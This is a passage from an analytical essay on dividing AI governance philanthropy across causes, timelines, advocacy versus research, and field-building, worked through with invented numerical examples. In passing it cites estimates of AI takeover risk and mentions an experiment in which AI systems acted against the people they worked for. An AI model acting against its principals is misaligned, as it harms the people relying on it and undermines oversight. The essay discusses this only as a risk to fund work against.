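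In one of his arguments for dividing the money, he imagines people with different values making an agreement before they know who will be rich. They might agree that whoever ends up with most of the money will support the others' causes until returns diminish strongly. By his estimate of those returns, the rich person's own cause would lose at most half of what it could have had, while the other causes would get far more than they otherwise would.

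Coefficient Giving's current statement of the policy, *Worldview Diversification*, relies mainly on the claim that some values cannot be measured on a common scale. It names four worldviews and puts catastrophe prevention and global health in different ones. Coefficient divides money partly by how credible it finds each worldview, and accepts that it will therefore not do the most good by any single standard. It calls its philosophical position controversial, and says that smaller donors, or those with firmer convictions, may reasonably fund only one area.

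Sempere (2023), in *A flaw in a simple version of worldview diversification*, shows that fixed yearly budgets can leave every worldview worse off. Take a funder with separate budgets for AI governance and health, and invented returns:

| | Good from $1 million at the margin, first year | Second year | Effect of moving $1 million to governance in the first year and back to health in the second |
|---|---|---|---|
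| AI governance | 10 governance units | 4 governance units | 10 − 4 = 6 more |
| Health | 2 health units | 5 health units | 5 − 2 = 3 more |

Both causes gain, and the funder doesn't have to decide how many health units a governance unit is worth. So the objection holds even if Coefficient is right that the two have no common scale. The funder still has to predict how each cause's opportunities will change, and Sempere admits that such estimates are very rudimentary for speculative work on the long-term future. He would prefer funders to estimate the relative value of different causes and equalise returns across causes and years. A funder that rejects such comparisons can still lend money from one cause's budget to another's. Open Philanthropy considered something similar when it discussed treating worldviews as agents that could trade and make agreements.

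Worldview diversification is much less helpful within AI governance. A funder torn between tackling unfair welfare software and preventing extinction has a reason to support both, because people who care most about one or the other may have values that no evidence will reconcile. But if two staff members disagree about how likely the audit law is to pass, the funder can combine their estimates and doesn't need to give each of them half the budget.

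### Bets that will probably fail

Risk-neutral giving leads to what Karnofsky called hits-based giving, in which a few enormous successes make up for many failures. His 2016 essay for Open Philanthropy treats two $1 million grants as equally promising. One would certainly prevent 500 early deaths, and the other would have a 10 per cent chance of preventing 5,000 and otherwise do nothing. He was willing to support work that was more than 90 per cent likely to fail. His historical examples include the Rockefeller Foundation's agricultural research, which led to the Green Revolution in crop yields, and Katharine McCormick's funding of the research behind the contraceptive pill.

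These cases show that one successful long shot can make up for many failures, but not how many failures there were for each success. Karnofsky acknowledged that survivorship bias may be at work. He also argued that philanthropists are unusually well placed to take such risks because they don't answer to voters or shareholders, and that an idea with strong evidence behind it probably already has funding. The argument about evidence applies well to policy work, where a funder can rarely test a campaign before paying for it.

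The estimate of the odds is the weak point. If the chance of preventing 5,000 deaths is actually 5 per cent, the risky grant is worth half as much as the safe one. Even estimates that are right on average can mislead a funder who picks the highest. For example, a set of risky projects might each be worth 400 units, with half estimated at 600 and half at 200. A funder comparing them with a reliable grant worth 500 will choose the projects estimated at 600, and each will achieve 100 units less than the reliable grant would have.

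Coefficient Giving's *Hits-Based Giving*, the current version of the policy, partly concedes this. Coefficient suspects that its models and intuitions are more often optimistic than pessimistic, and sees this as a practical reason to favour lower-risk grants. It now asks grantees for clear goals and has staff forecast the odds of success and track the results. Karnofsky's 2016 essay defended making some grants that the staff's friends strongly supported and few outsiders found interesting, because he thought avoiding them would mean missing some of the best opportunities. But grants chosen this way are also likely to share the same mistakes.

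A grant can also do harm, so both versions of the policy tell staff to consider the worst plausible case. The current version gives the example of a badly run campaign that sets back its own goal. If the grant with a 10 per cent chance of preventing 5,000 deaths also had a 10 per cent chance of causing 2,000, its expected value would fall from 500 to 300 net deaths prevented.

A funder that practises hits-based giving can still spread its money across many projects. If each project independently has a 10 per cent chance of success, the chance that all of them fail is 35 per cent with ten projects and 4 per cent with thirty. The expected good per dollar is the same either way, but a funder with thirty projects is more likely to have a success to learn from.

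### How timelines change the division

Some work pays off within months and some takes a decade, so the value of each depends on when advanced AI arrives. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) recommends weighting each scenario by its probability and by "leverage", the good that a given strategy would do if that scenario came true.

Suppose a funder can spend $1 million on either emergency plans that regulators could use immediately or a fellowship for university students. It thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that AI will soon take over all AI research and a 70 per cent chance that this will happen much later.

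| | Good if soon (30%) | Good if later (70%) | Expected good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency plans | 6 | 1 | 0.3 × 6 + 0.7 × 1 = 2.5 |
| Student fellowship | 0 | 4 | 0.3 × 0 + 0.7 × 4 = 2.8 |

The fellowship comes out slightly ahead. The two are equal when the chance of the early scenario is one in three, and at 40 per cent the plans lead by 3.0 to 2.4. A funder whose forecast moves from 30 to 40 per cent should therefore switch its next $1 million from the fellowship to the plans. How it divides its whole budget should depend on how quickly each line's returns fall as spending grows, as well as on the probabilities, so a 30 per cent chance of the early scenario is not enough reason to spend 30 per cent of the budget on it.

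Forethought points out that preventing an AI takeover does more good if the world that survives goes on to do well, which such calculations often leave out. Two people made separate rough estimates for Forethought of how much this matters. They valued a future without takeover about 30 to 50 per cent more highly if AI research is fully automated by 2035 than if it is by 2027, mainly because a sudden transition makes an extreme concentration of power more likely. They also rated 2035 above 2045, because they expect authoritarian governments to have more influence by then. In the example, if success in the later scenario is worth 40 per cent more, the two grants are equally good when the early scenario has a 41 per cent chance, rather than 33 per cent.

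These estimates are fragile, and Forethought says it might have reached a different order with a slightly different model or on a different day. Its distinction between money and labour has a firmer basis. An experienced researcher can start work on the early scenario today, whereas a funder would struggle to make good use of tens of billions of dollars before the end of 2027. Forethought therefore suggests that people who can work directly on preventing takeover should concentrate on short timelines, and that funders should focus on timelines closer to 2035. It tentatively favours even longer timelines for work on how well the future goes if there is no takeover. But some work for later scenarios has to begin now, since nobody can produce experienced officials or a Chinese AI safety field at short notice.

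### Spending now or later

Saving is another use for the money, so the same rule applies. A funder should save a dollar if it expects that dollar to do more good later. Karnofsky (2016), in *Good Ventures and Giving Now vs. Later (2016 Update)*, relates this choice to the funding bar, the lowest expected cost-effectiveness at which a funder will still make a grant. A higher bar today leaves more money for later years.

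Cook and Corlouer tried to calculate the best rate of spending. In their model, a single funder controls all the money for reducing AI risk and each year divides it among research, influence and savings, which earn a return. Research and influence accumulate, and together they determine how prepared the world is when artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives. The chance of a good outcome rises with preparedness along an S-shaped curve, so extra preparation helps little at first, then a great deal, then little again. They looked for the spending plan that gives the highest chance of success, averaged over the possible arrival dates.

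Cook estimated that doubling a year's spending on influence buys only 15 per cent more of it. At that rate, $10 million spent in one year buys about 1.6 times as much influence as $1 million, whereas $1 million a year for ten years buys ten times as much, before any of it fades. This favours steady spending. Cook also assumed that influence loses half its value about every 2.8 years, which favours waiting, because most of what a funder buys eight years too early would be gone by the time it was needed. But he assumed that competition makes influence more expensive, with a dollar in 2022 buying 60 per cent of what it bought in 2015, which favours spending sooner.

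The best average rates for 2022 to 2030, as a share of the funder's capital each year, were roughly as follows. A range means Cook and Corlouer give more than one figure.

| Difficulty of making AGI go well | Median arrival 2030 | Median arrival 2040 | Median arrival 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% | 18% | 15% |
| Medium | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| Hard | 35% | 6–8% | 5–9% |

They believed the field was spending at most 3 per cent, which is lower than all of these figures. The S-shaped curve explains why difficulty has one effect in the first column and the opposite effect in the other two. When time is short and the problem is hard, the funder has to spend quickly to reach the steep part of the curve at all. With more time, it can save and reach that part later.

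The direction of the result is more believable than the percentages. The model has around 40 adjustable inputs, and Cook says he thought about each for at least five minutes, "sometimes no more". It also leaves out research funded by others, which he and Corlouer expect is its biggest weakness. For governance, a more serious weakness may be that spending in the model can't affect the date AGI arrives. They think this makes little difference if AGI is close, but some policies aim to slow development, and the model doesn't count any benefit from the delay.

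Cook estimated that the field had $32.3 billion, slightly over half of which ($17 billion) belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried. His company, FTX, collapsed the month after the model came out. The model assumes that savings grow smoothly, by 20 per cent a year at first and eventually by 8.5 per cent, with no chance of a sudden loss. Including that chance would strengthen the case for spending early.

A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum version of *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* called the model's 2 per cent discount rate, which covers risks such as a catastrophe unrelated to AI, far too high. A lower rate would weaken the case for spending now. The commenter also found it strange that the model's heaviest spending comes after the most likely date for AGI, and wondered whether that counted against the whole model. *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI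 safety?* describes a different model, in which donors decide once a decade and still get some value from money left over after AGI. It too favours faster spending when timelines are shorter, so that conclusion doesn't depend on treating leftover money as worthless.

### Policy windows

Both models change gradually, but politics often doesn't. The political scientist John Kingdon argued that a policy usually passes when three things come together: officials see a problem as urgent, a workable proposal is ready, and the political mood is favourable. He called this a policy window. A disaster or an election can open one, and it may close before anybody has drafted a bill.

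Political conditions can change within months. Early in 2026, a funder might have judged an audit law hopeless because of the super PAC that opposes AI regulation. That funder would have had reason to reconsider by October, a few weeks before the midterm elections, because the PAC's new donations had stopped and its rivals had become a major source of election money.

Better prospects don't always make the next dollar more useful. Use the earlier simplification that a bill's chance of passing equals its supporters' share of the money spent on it:

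| Supporters' money | Opponents' money | Chance of passing | Gain from another $1 million for supporters |
|---|---|---|---|
| $25 million | $100 million | 20% | 0.63 points |
| $25 million | $25 million | 50% | 0.98 points |
| $100 million | $25 million | 80% | 0.16 points |

The next dollar does more good when a bill's opponents withdraw, but much less if many other supporters also step in, even though the bill is then likely to pass. A funder should therefore ask both whether there is an opportunity to pass the bill and who else is responding to it.

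Funders should keep some money in reserve because a window for advocacy may open later. Suppose $1 million of advocacy does 1 unit of good in an ordinary year and 6 in a year with an open window, and there is a 20 per cent chance of a window next year. Waiting a year then does an expected 0.2 × 6 + 0.8 × 1, or 2 units of good. If other donors also spend during the window and cut the 6 to 2, the expected good falls to 1.2 units, and a modest risk that the money will come too late could cancel the advantage of waiting. Cook and Corlouer found a similar benefit when they modelled a "fire alarm", a period in which funders know that AGI is close. Being able to spend 10 per cent of their money in the six months before AGI arrives improved the model's measure of success by 36 per cent. It also raised the best rate of spending before the alarm.

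A reserve is useful only if the funder can move fast and has something to fund. Coefficient says it once took a grant from proposal to approval in three days, but nobody can train an auditor or test an audit method in that time. The study and the fellowship therefore have to come before the window opens, while the funder can hold part of the campaign's budget until then. Even then, the window may close too soon. After COVID-19, when the problem was highly visible, Coefficient supported advocacy for stronger pandemic preparedness. The campaign had early momentum, but most of the funding it sought was never authorised.

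## Should more money go to research or to advocacy?

Preparing for a policy window takes both research and persuasion, but funders of AI governance have mostly paid for research. Two advocates argue that this is a mistake. Jason Green-Lowe directed the Center for AI Policy (CAIP), which lobbied the US Congress for strict AI safety laws. He began his seven-essay series, *An Activist View of AI Governance* (2025), as CAIP was running out of money. CeSIA's head makes a similar case about Europe and international institutions in *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*. Both acknowledge that they stood to gain from the shift they recommend.

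### Counting researchers and advocates

Green-Lowe estimated in 2025 that the United States had the equivalent of 202.5 full-time AI governance researchers and 55.75 full-time advocates, or 3.6 researchers for every advocate. He used organisations' websites and LinkedIn profiles to sort people, mainly by job title. Researchers, fellows and policy analysts counted as researchers, while government relations, communications and engagement staff counted as advocates. He divided managers' time between the two groups and allocated support staff in proportion. He left out technical researchers, government employees and people who recruit or train others. He hasn't published the list, partly because some organisations prefer to keep a low profile.

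The CeSIA essay also gives a figure of about 3.6 researchers per advocate, but it takes this from Green-Lowe, so there is only one estimate. The essay's claim that about a fifth of the field's 500 people do advocacy seems to come from the same figure, since that ratio would make advocates 22 per cent of the total. If so, the essay applies an American ratio to the whole world.

The ratio depends on debatable choices about whom to count. Green-Lowe excluded CAIP's ten staff because he expected them to lose their jobs, which makes advocates look scarcer. He also excluded Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, and British organisations whose work is relevant to American policy, which makes researchers look scarcer. The table recalculates the ratio under other choices, and its last row is hypothetical.

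| Change to the count | Researchers | Advocates | Researchers per advocate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 202.5 | 55.75 | 3.6 |
| Add CAIP's ten staff, all as advocates | 202.5 | 65.75 | 3.1 |
| Add Epoch AI's 22 staff, all as researchers | 224.5 | 55.75 | 4.0 |
| Add 64 staff at three British research organisations | 266.5 | 55.75 | 4.8 |
| Treat a quarter of researchers' time as advocacy | 151.9 | 106.4 | 1.4 |

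Green-Lowe considered researchers who also talk to officials. He assumed they spend 10 per cent of their time on it and are half as effective as professionals, which gives a ratio of about 2.8. But the 10 per cent is a guess, and a policy analyst at a Washington think tank could easily spend much more time briefing congressional staff. The count is good evidence that far fewer people have advocacy as their main job, but weaker evidence of how much advocacy takes place.

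CeSIA's head would like one advocate for every researcher, or perhaps three. He presents this target as a rough judgement and doesn't derive it from an estimate of what another advocate would achieve. If nobody new joined the 2025 workforce, about 73 researchers would have to become advocates to reach equal numbers, and 138, about two-thirds of all researchers, would have to switch to reach three to one. If no researchers switched, funders would have to pay for about 147 more advocates to reach equal numbers and about 550 more to reach three to one.

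### Why the ratio might be backwards

Green-Lowe wants more advocates than researchers because he thinks governance research does good mostly by making advocates more effective. On this view, the value of research depends on how many advocates there are to use it, just as a surveyor is worth hiring for a crew of a thousand builders but not for a crew of two.

Suppose one more researcher would make every advocate 1 per cent more effective. With 200 advocates, the researcher would add the equivalent of two advocates. With 56, the 2025 headcount, the researcher would add the equivalent of only 0.56 of an advocate, so the funder should hire an advocate instead. To match another advocate at that headcount, a researcher would have to make every advocate about 1.8 per cent more effective. The first few researchers may well have done that, but it's harder to believe that the 203rd would.

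Green-Lowe also thinks much of the research is too far from decisions. Officials who write or enforce rules change companies' incentives directly, and advocates who persuade those officials are one step away. People who draft bills are two steps away, those who comment on proposals are three, and those who write general theory are four. If each step had an even chance of failing, work four steps away would succeed 6 per cent of the time. He would put perhaps 10 to 20 per cent of the field on drafting and most of the rest on advocacy.

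However, research stays useful for longer than a surveyor's lines. Once somebody has worked out how to audit an AI system, every later advocate can use the method, and so can regulators and companies that never meet an advocate. The research is therefore worth more than the number of advocates working today would suggest. Green-Lowe's better argument is that the field already has a long list of "orphaned" policies that nobody has drafted in detail or taken to politicians. If the list is as long as he believes, another idea adds little, however long it lasts. This argument also doesn't need the unknown exponents in the earlier model of researchers and advocates, because unused proposals are direct evidence that advocacy is the input in short supply.

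### From known safeguards to persuaded officials

CeSIA's head first argues that companies don't apply known safeguards. His essay cites SaferAI's ratings of companies' risk management, in which the best company, Anthropic, scored 35 per cent. A company that adopted every good practice found at any of its rivals would score 59 per cent. The American government's AI Action Plan includes checks on orders for synthetic DNA, which could stop someone from buying the parts of a pathogen, but these checks are still not compulsory.

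The ratings only partly support this step. The 24 points between 35 and 59 show that every company leaves out things that another company has managed to do. The 41 points above 59 are for things that no company does, and one can't tell from the scores whether companies lack the will or the knowledge. CeSIA's head concedes that nobody knows how to align a superintelligence, which means getting an AI far more capable than people to pursue the goals people intend. His claim about known safeguards concerns current and near-future systems.

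The second step is that the safeguards are missing because officials have not been persuaded. He describes a ladder on which officials first learn that serious people worry about AI, then become convinced themselves, then push for safety, and finally do so even when it hurts them politically. He estimates that at least a third of the policymakers he has met in international forums were below the first rung, and that about three members of Congress have reached the top. Green-Lowe reports similar ignorance in Washington. In December 2024 he met with at least five congressional offices that were surprised to learn that existing whistleblower laws don't cover AI developers.

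These are two advocates' impressions of the people they happened to meet, but such ignorance is plausible, and the small number of UN submissions that raised existential risk is consistent with it. It is less clear that ignorance explains the inaction, since CeSIA's head accepts that some officials have heard the argument and rejected it. He also reports that the American policy writer Dean Ball observed, after the AI summit in Delhi, that many people in global policy circles regard "AGI" as an American imperialist idea. CeSIA's head concludes that the field needs advocates who are independent of American companies, rather than more papers, although by his own account, Ball changed some minds in Delhi with a report.

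His figures on access are the Corporate Europe Observatory counts given earlier, in which industry had 84 of the European Commission's 97 senior meetings on AI in 2023. Google had ten, nearly as many as all of civil society, and the single meeting with academics fits the claim that researchers rarely reach officials by themselves. But the count doesn't show how many meetings each side requested. More campaigners would probably get more meetings if the Commission accepted nearly all of campaigners' requests, but they might not if it refused most of them. The figures also date from a year when the European Union was negotiating its AI Act, which gave companies unusual reason to meet officials.

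The third step is that persuasion takes repetition. CeSIA's head cites work by the political scientists David Broockman and Joshua Kalla, in which ten-minute doorstep conversations shifted attitudes by about 0.08 standard deviations, enough to move a person from the middle of the population to about the 53rd percentile. This is his basis for claiming that a single meeting with an official achieves almost nothing.

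The experiments tested voters, on subjects other than AI. An official who has never heard of a risk might learn more from one meeting than a voter who already has an opinion, and the first rung of the ladder requires only awareness. A small effect from one conversation also doesn't show that ten would have a large one. Ten conversations would bring the listener to about the 79th percentile if each added the full 0.08, but no number of them would bring the listener past the 56th if each added half as much as the one before. CeSIA's head relies on research into advertising and news coverage for evidence that effects build up, and these are even less like a meeting with a minister than the experiments were.

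Policymakers also have little time for AI. Green-Lowe has estimated that the average congressional staffer has only 20 to 30 minutes a year to think about it, which a single meeting would use up. Several groups can get around this by reaching different people in the same office or institution, and CeSIA's head wants funders to stop treating such overlap as waste.

### What political will would buy

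The CeSIA essay illustrates the stakes with estimates by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Greenblatt put the risk of an AI takeover at about 45 per cent in a world much like today's, where perhaps ten people in each company are trying to implement safety measures. With a strong international agreement, real enforcement and a slowdown in development, he put it at about 7 per cent. By July 2026 he had raised the second figure to about 19 per cent, so the relative reduction in risk fell from 84 to 58 per cent. A commenter on the essay, evidently Greenblatt, says that the reduction depends heavily on how well governments carry out the plan and that the newer estimates define the plans differently.

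The estimates are one forecaster's tentative judgements and changed a lot in a short time, so funders shouldn't put much weight on their exact sizes. More importantly, they describe how much better a different world would be, which corresponds to importance in the ITN framework. A funder also needs to know how much advocacy would improve the chance of reaching that world. Suppose that $10 million of advocacy raises the chance of the strong agreement by 0.1 percentage points. That would cut takeover risk by about 0.026 points on the later figures and 0.038 on the earlier ones. A $10 million research programme that reduced the risk in today's world from 45 to 44.9 per cent would achieve more in either case. Both effects are invented, and a funder can't tell from Greenblatt's figures which is more likely.

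Political will and research aren't alternatives in the estimates either, because part of the agreement's benefit comes from giving companies time to apply technical safety work, and someone has to do that work first.

### The closure of the Center for AI Policy

CAIP tried roughly what both authors recommend. It began in June 2023 with four volunteers who had no political experience. Its model bill would have required private audits of the most advanced AI systems and let a small government office block a release if the audit was inadequate. The bill was much like the audit law in the $10 million example. In under two years, CAIP held 406 meetings with congressional offices. By May 2025 it had $150,000 left, enough for about five weeks, and it closed after most of the large AI safety funders turned it down.

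Green-Lowe argues that CAIP's work was going well and that funders misjudged it. Three congressional offices accepted CAIP's edits to their bills, though none of those bills passed. CAIP was also the only listed endorser of a bill on the screening of synthetic DNA orders. In 2024, several donors wrote six-figure cheques after a half-hour call. A year later, funders told him that other opportunities looked more promising or that politics no longer seemed an effective route to AI safety, but they gave no specific criticism of CAIP's work. He attributes the funders' decision to grantmaking teams having too little experience of politics or of mainstream philanthropy.

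A member of CAIP's policy staff later gave a more mixed account, saying that CAIP had hired too quickly, some people were in the wrong jobs, staff disagreed about strategy, and two of the founding team left early. One person who left had become less hopeful that Congress would pass major legislation in the next few years and was not excited about the team. The staff member admitted that nobody really knew CAIP's impact. Several people who knew the funders had said that CAIP's own shortcomings mattered more than any general dislike of advocacy.

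Outsiders who read CAIP's appeal for donations raised other concerns. One commenter warned of adverse selection, because an organisation that every major funder has refused probably has faults those funders know about but won't make public. Advocacy can offend officials or use up their patience in ways that a small donor would never see. Another commenter found CAIP's achievements hard to verify. Green-Lowe replied that he would gladly have taken doubtful funders to meetings.

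At least one funder told Green-Lowe that it considered how much good a group's laws would do and how close they had come to passing. He thought this should have favoured CAIP, whose laws were unlikely to pass but would do far more good if they did. Suppose CAIP's audit bill would do 1,000 units of good, while a rival's modest bill would do 20 and has a 10 per cent chance of passing. The rival's bill has an expected value of 2 units, so CAIP's bill is better only if its chance of passing is above 0.2 per cent. Nobody can estimate a bill's chance of passing to a tenth of a percentage point.

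Open Philanthropy gave a large grant to another advocacy group, Americans for Responsible Innovation, so CAIP's closure is poor evidence that funders reject advocacy as such. The closure also doesn't show that CAIP was ineffective, because the funders never made their reasons public. The same staff member estimated in 2025 that about 2.5 per cent of all AI safety funding, or $20 million a year, went to direct advocacy, with a 90 per cent range of 1 to 15 per cent. The total includes technical research, so the estimate doesn't show how funders divide their governance money.

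### Objections to a shift towards advocacy

Dean Ball's main objection is that early laws can lock in mistakes. According to the CeSIA essay, Ball takes superintelligence fairly seriously but thinks light regulation is safer because the American government is incompetent and self-serving. CeSIA's head replies that he and Ball mainly disagree about how great the danger is. He argues that if the chance of a takeover is about one in two, doing nothing is far riskier than passing a bad law.

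This reply works against some costs of regulation but not others. Suppose that the chance of a takeover is 50 per cent and that a law has a 20 per cent chance of cutting it by a tenth. The expected benefit is 1 percentage point. If the law also has a 10 per cent chance of blocking a better one that would have cut the risk by a fifth, the expected loss is 1 point too. If the chance of a takeover were only 5 per cent, the benefit and the loss would each be 0.1 points and would still cancel. Greater danger therefore increases the expected harm from blocking a better law as much as it increases the expected benefit of the law that passes.

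The size of the danger matters when the cost is money. Green-Lowe estimated that complying with CAIP's proposals would cost industry about $1 billion a year. He compared this with a 0.1 per cent chance of preventing a billion deaths, which is worth $1 trillion if each life is valued at $1 million. The conclusion depends almost entirely on the 0.1 per cent, which he assumed. Lock-in is a real concern because Congress, on average, fully repeals less than one law in each two-year term. CAIP's side answered that worried critics could ask for a law that expires unless Congress renews it.

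Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, warns that raising awareness can backfire when advocates have nothing concrete to propose. People who become convinced that AI will be enormously powerful may race to build it, as the founders of OpenAI did. CeSIA's head partly agrees but says advocates now have clear requests, such as firm enforcement of the code of practice under the EU's AI Act. His own experience suggests that officials may draw the wrong lesson even when advocates have clear requests. After Anthropic's Mythos model showed what AI could do in cyberattacks, he saw a strong push in Europe for technological "sovereignty", while safety seemed to become even less of a priority.

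That experience also bears on another objection, perhaps the strongest in his view, that advocates could simply wait for an accident to persuade everyone, as accidents did in aviation and nuclear power. He replies that officials interpret an event through what they already believe. In his meetings after Mythos, they accepted the cyber risk but went no further, and some asked whether it was just hype. This supports some advocacy before a crisis but doesn't show how much is enough. Mythos may still have done more for awareness than all the campaign groups combined, as he partly concedes.

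Advocacy can also provoke opponents. Green-Lowe argues that the opposition already exists, counting 299 federal lobbyists who worked for Meta, OpenAI, Alphabet and Amazon in 2024, and that keeping quiet gains nothing because no AI safety bill could get past all of them unnoticed. But most of these lobbyists also work on many other subjects, and one commenter pointed out that some represented both OpenAI and an AI safety group at the same time. Companies with this many lobbyists will notice a bill, but how hard they fight it may still depend on what advocates do, as in the earlier example where opponents matched the advocates' spending.

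CeSIA's head disputes the view that political action committees already meet the need for advocacy, arguing that they try to influence voters and rarely reach the 100 to 1,000 people who decide policy. This is fair for officials in Brussels or at the UN, whom American election spending hardly affects. But members of Congress respond to election money, so the committees probably reduce the value of an extra dollar of advocacy there. A count of advocates' jobs also leaves out this spending. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them* calculates that at least $5.5 million from undisclosed donors other than Anthropic reached super PACs through Public First Action, a group that favours AI safety. That figure covers only one kind of donation. Secret donors could also make officials trust safety advocates less, including those with no connection to the committees.

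Access to officials is a harder problem, because technical and diplomatic bodies invite groups they regard as serious and neutral. CeSIA's head says this is part of why they invite CeSIA. But he argues that a mature field can have some groups working inside institutions and others campaigning outside, and that speaking frankly is less risky than it was. CeSIA's own behaviour shows that some risk remains. It removed the page about AI risks from its website to look more institutional. He now calls that an error, but when a reader urged him to restore the page, he said it wasn't a priority because the website is mostly there to help CeSIA gain access to institutions. The practical answer for funders is to pay different organisations for the two roles, since one group's public campaign could end another's quiet access if they share a name.

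Finally, unanswered technical questions limit what advocates can ask for. One version of this view is that governments will start to take AI seriously on their own as it improves, but will lack a reliable way to verify an agreement. CeSIA's head thinks that governments may do so too late and that basic verification is good enough to begin with. A commenter on his essay worried that AI systems that keep learning after release could make today's tests misleading, so advocates might win laws that require the wrong tests. CeSIA's head replied that compulsory tests and incident reports would produce the evidence needed to discover this.

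That reply is convincing for incident reporting, which a government can require before anyone knows how to prevent the incidents. It is weaker for the audit law. If auditors can't yet detect dangerous faults, they could certify unsafe systems, and neither they nor the public would learn of the error until something went wrong.

### What kind of research do advocates need?

Neither author wants research to stop. CeSIA's head favours more research on open questions, such as whether AI systems could be sentient, and his essay ends with a list of studies that would directly help advocates.

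Some research would improve what advocates ask for. Researchers could work out which demands the European AI Office should put to companies first, check whether the danger thresholds that companies publish make sense, or draft treaty terms that several countries could adopt. Green-Lowe similarly urges researchers who comment on policy proposals to draft an actual policy and publish it with their paper. He asks those who write general theory to comment on a specific policy instead. He also suggests that researchers who have spent four weeks on a paper spend another eight hours trying to get it to someone who can act on it.

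Other research would give advocates evidence to present. CeSIA's head describes the same experiment in all his presentations, one in which AI systems acted against the people they worked for. Researchers can also make it cheaper for companies to agree to safeguards. CeSIA's head proposes a shared library of ready-made safeguards, so that Mistral or a Chinese developer would not have to build its own.

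Research on persuasion is scarce, but the little that exists suggests that advocates' instincts can be wrong. A professional advocate who commented on the essay described a trial by Social Change Lab with about 3,500 participants, which tested how 11 possible harms from AI affected people's willingness to act. People raised job loss first without prompting, but it was among the least effective harms at getting them to act. Reading about AI in warfare made people more concerned about extinction than reading about extinction did. The trial tested the public, so it can't settle what would persuade a minister's adviser. If similar results hold for officials, though, one such study could improve thousands of meetings with them.

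CeSIA's head would also fund research that might prove him wrong. Such research might show, for example, that people using AI to seize power is a greater danger than AI seizing power for itself. If so, advocates who had already won strong government control over AI might have increased the danger of people seizing power.

Much of the dispute is therefore about the type of research, which Green-Lowe's ratio doesn't measure. If 100 of the researchers he counts switched from general theory to drafting bills, advocates would have far more to offer officials, but the ratio would still be 3.6 because most of those researchers would keep their job titles. A disagreement about the amount would remain, because 56 advocates can hold only so many meetings, however good their material. But the case for changing the type is stronger, because it requires only that advocates can use some papers more easily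 than others. The case for one advocate per researcher, or three, depends on returns that neither author has measured.

In deciding where the $10 million should go, the details of the university's proposal matter more than whether it is called research. A survey of how people define an audit would be several steps from influencing any decision. But legislators could use a test of which methods catch faults planted in AI systems to decide what the audit law should require, and the campaign would have good reason to want the results before it settles the wording of its bill.

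## How much should go to training and recruiting people?

Green-Lowe's count of researchers and advocates leaves out the people who recruit and train them. Asya Bergal, who makes capacity-building grants at Coefficient Giving, thinks too few people do that work. Bergal (2026) argues in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* that many of the people GovAI, RAND and Britain's AI Security Institute are now hiring would do more good by starting or helping to build training organisations.

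### The multiplier, with numbers

If a researcher spends a little time persuading an equally able friend to join the field, and the friend stays for a whole career, the researcher almost doubles the good that their own career does. To use invented numbers, a researcher with 30 working years ahead might spend one of them on recruiting. The researcher then does 29 years of research and the friend adds 30 years of work, for a total of 59 years instead of 30, or 1.97 times as much.

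Bergal says this depends on how good the recruiter's own work would have been and how easy it is to persuade people of similar talent. The doubling also requires that the friend would not have joined anyway, finds a job and stays in it. The table gives each condition a modest value, which is also invented.

| Condition | Modest value | Years of work added so far |
|---|---|---|
| Would not have joined anyway | 40% likely | 12 |
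| Is as able as the recruiter | 75% as productive | 9 |
| Finds a post | 60% likely | 5.4 |
| Stays | for half a career | 2.7 |

The recruiter's total is now 31.7 years (29 + 2.7), and the multiplier has fallen from 1.97 to 1.06. If finding such a friend took three years, the recruiter would have done slightly more good by sticking to research.

Training programmes can still do well on these values because they reach many people at once. Someone who brings in ten such recruits a year adds 27 years of other people's work for each year of their own. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* describes BlueDot Impact, a team of seven that runs online courses. BlueDot has reached more than 7,000 people, of whom nearly 1,000 now have full-time AI safety jobs. If the courses account for a tenth of those careers, BlueDot has added nearly 100 careers.

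The share of a tenth is an assumption, but even at a hundredth, BlueDot's seven staff would have added more careers than their own. The figure of a thousand is harder to interpret because 80,000 Hours also says the whole field had just over a thousand full-time workers in 2025. Either most of the field has taken a BlueDot course or the two counts define the field differently. Some of the thousand may well have decided to work on AI safety before they enrolled.

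Several programmes can also count the same person. Catherine Brewer, who now works on AI governance grants at Coefficient, found 80,000 Hours before university, joined an effective altruism group at Oxford, and then completed two fellowships, the second at GovAI. If each of the four counted her as one career gained, together they would report four. She guessed that the people she met at Oxford made her take AI safety seriously about six months sooner, which led to the first fellowship. Her colleague Julian Hazell said he would probably have found his way into AI governance anyway, but that a grant and the GovAI fellowship made him useful much faster. In the 30-year example, a recruit who would have joined anyway and only starts six months earlier adds half a year of work, which is less than the year the recruiter gave up.

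### What 329 people remembered

Bergal's main evidence that programmes change careers comes from two surveys her team ran in 2020 and 2023. The team asked people who worked on global catastrophic risks, or seemed likely to, what had influenced their careers. One question asked for their four most important influences without suggesting any, so people could answer "my partner" or "inherent curiosity". In 2023, 60 per cent of the 329 respondents named a programme or organisation that the team was funding. University groups came first, with 25 per cent, followed by 80,000 Hours with 20 per cent, effective altruism conferences with 12 per cent, and the writings of Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and prominent writer on AI risk, with 11 per cent.

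These answers are strong evidence that programmes have some influence, but they don't show how much. The respondents were already in or near the field, so the survey missed university group members who lost interest or were put off by a bad meeting. The results would look the same whether the 82 respondents who named a university group came from 500 group members or 50,000.

The answers also rely on memory, and people can sincerely remember a group as a turning point even if they would have joined the field without it. Bergal warns that her team found respondents in an ad hoc way, partly through the organisations it was assessing, and that people may have thought of Coefficient's grantees because Coefficient was asking. The team tries to correct for some of this when it uses the data.

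The survey mostly captures influences from 2020 to 2022, so its ranking of programmes is out of date. MATS, a fellowship that pairs new researchers with mentors, had only recently started, and only six people named it. It is now one of the team's biggest grantees. The list of common influences also includes no governance fellowships, so a funder can't use it to compare that kind of programme with a university group.

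### What the money buys

Bergal's team has 11 staff, a third of Coefficient's AI grantmaking capacity. It gave away more than $150 million in 2025. If all of that went to AI, it was about 43 per cent of the $351 million Coefficient committed to the field that year. In 2026 the team gave $50 million over two years to Kairos, which supports university groups and runs research mentorships and workshops. That is $25 million a year, about twice GovAI's total spending in 2025 ($11.9 million).

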